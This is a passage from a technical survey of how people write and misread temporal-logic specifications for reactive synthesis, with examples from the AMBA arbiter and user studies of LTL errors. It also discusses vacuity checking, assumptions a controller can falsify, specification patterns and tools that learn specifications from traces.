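The other two formulas have the same form, with the names exchanged. Each "or" should be an "and". As printed, all three mean only that the signals are never *all* on together, so LEN1 and LEN4 may both be on. An idle master that gets the bus then would have to announce a single transfer and a burst of four at once.

Other researchers have reused the arbiter's specification, so the effort of writing it has served more than one project. *The First Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2014)* (2015) took 108 benchmark problems from it. But a different method can require yet another version. *Parameterized Synthesis Case Study* (2014) had to replace the arbiter's global signals and assumptions with local ones and write separate specifications for master 0 and the others.

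### Formulas without effect and assumptions that the system can break

A program could have caught the slip in the master's specification. The three formulas are equivalent, so deleting any two of them changes nothing. Vacuity checking looks for parts of a specification that make no difference, since people seldom write such parts on purpose. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives this example:

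F[0,10]( speed > 100 ∨ F[0,10] speed > 80 )

Any speed above 100 is also above 80, so the first condition has no effect, and the formula only requires the speed to exceed 80 at some point in the first 20 time units. A checker that treated the two comparisons as unrelated propositions would miss this, so the method first has to determine how they are related.

An assumption can cause a different problem if the system is able to make it false. Suppose that a robot must keep visiting a room, and that the door stays shut while the robot leans against it:

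- Assumption: GF(open ∧ ¬lean)
- Guarantee: GF inside

The assumption is that, infinitely often, the door is open and the robot is not leaning on it. A controller that leans on the door forever makes the assumption false, and so satisfies the specification without ever entering the room. The stricter version of GR(1) doesn't prevent this, because it concerns only step rules and the broken assumption is a recurring goal. Shahar Maoz and Jan Oliver Ringert, who developed the Spectra language, describe such specifications as not well separated. Changing the assumption to GF(open ∨ lean) fixes the problem here, because leaning then makes the assumption true and the controller can't use it to avoid entering the room.

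The rewritten arbiter specification, as printed, appears to have a similar weakness. One assumption requires the second transfer of a four-transfer burst to follow the first as soon as the slave is ready. Another requires a new sequence to start as soon as the slave is ready if the arbiter has announced a new access. Suppose the slave delays the first transfer of an unlocked burst and the arbiter announces a new access in the meantime. Once the slave is ready, the masters cannot satisfy both assumptions, and a third assumption prevents the slave from delaying forever. The environment must therefore break an assumption, which releases the arbiter from its guarantees. None of the 12 guarantees forbids the arbiter from announcing a new access during the delay, although the synthesised circuit may never do so.

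### Remedies and what they achieve

**Specification patterns** are templates for common requirements, such as "p is never true" or "q always follows p". An author picks a template and fills in the propositions, so the temporal operators are already correct. Greenman and colleagues didn't test patterns, but we can roughly estimate the benefit from their data. The 57 students wrote about 134 wrong formulas, of which 47 had a missing or unnecessary G. Templates could have prevented at most about a third of the errors by supplying the correct G operators. They might also have prevented other errors, such as the wrong formula for "exactly once", if the author chose the right template.

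**Structured English** replaces the symbols with words. The evidence that it helps readers is weak, since the indented text in the experiment by Siu and colleagues did not make participants more accurate. For writers, words can introduce new errors. Electrum, a language that adds LTL to the modelling tool Alloy, used "after" for X. Some students wrote "Red after (not Red)", as they would in English, and Electrum accepted it because it inserted an "and" between the two parts. Results suggested an improvement after the course changed the name to "next_state". Alloy's developers also agreed to stop inserting "and" between terms on the same line.

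**Tools that show examples** let users check a formula against what they meant. In STL Debugger, a user writes a formula, looks at signals that satisfy it and revises it if the signals look wrong. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes how its authors used the tool to formalise dangerous traffic situations. They found it helpful even with their background in logic, though this is their personal experience and not a measurement.

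Hurley and colleagues measured something similar by giving 55 adults a simpler grid game with only two possible answers, "valid" and "invalid". Before answering, two groups had to construct either three permitted routes that won or one that lost. For one of these groups, a program checked whether the routes satisfied the specification.

| Group | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No examples | 62% |
| Own examples, unchecked | 66% |
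| Own examples, checked by a program | 67% |

The differences were not statistically significant. The scoring also disadvantaged the third group, because it counted an answer as wrong whenever a participant gave up on finding a permitted route and guessed. Examples may help a little, but even with them people misjudged a third of the specifications. A specification with three winning routes can still be invalid, because one losing route is enough to invalidate it.

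**Learning from traces** avoids writing formulas by hand. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026) presents GR1MINE, which keeps the fixed form of a GR(1) specification and searches only for the propositional content. It solved 98 of 120 benchmark problems within three minutes each, and all 98 specifications were realizable. A miner for unrestricted LTL solved 51, and 24 per cent of its results were unrealizable. These results show that GR1MINE is fast and that synthesis tools can use its output. They don't show that the output is what an engineer wants, because a formula can fit every example and still be wrong about a situation that none of them contains.

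Language models can also write specifications, though someone still has to read them. Anand and colleagues justify using language models partly by the difficulty experts have in writing specifications.

Training has the clearest effect, although the evidence comes from comparing different groups. Students on the 2023 agents course, which specialises in synthesis and planning, correctly answered 92 per cent of a set of questions on ordinary LTL. The beginners improved only slightly after their lecture, but their second set of questions was harder. Siu and colleagues report that in earlier experiments with Z, another specification language, years of experience predicted correct interpretation better than the type of training did. Short courses helped people to read specifications but not to interpret them correctly.

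Teaching could improve, since the misconceptions are specific enough to teach against, and the researchers behind the surveys have built an online LTL Tutor to address them. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) introduces the problem by contrasting two readings of "x until y", which differ in whether x may stay true or must become false when y becomes true.

### Recorded working time

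Few of these studies recorded how long people worked. In *Little Tricky Logic*, the 57 students took a median of 93 minutes for 19 questions, or about five minutes per question, including any time the browser tab was idle. At the LTLf symposium, 10 of the 24 researchers finished a shorter set in the 15 minutes allowed. Siu and colleagues reported accuracy and confidence but not time.

None of these results show how long real specifications take to write. At five minutes per property, the rewritten arbiter's 21 properties would take less than two hours, but the students were given finished sentences to translate, and nearly half of their formulas were wrong. Godhal and colleagues also had to work out what the sentences should be. They report the synthesis time for every number of masters from 2 to 16, but not how long the rewriting took. The closest figure for a complete policy is the few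 hours per benchmark that He and colleagues needed for their tool-call rules, starting from a language model's draft.
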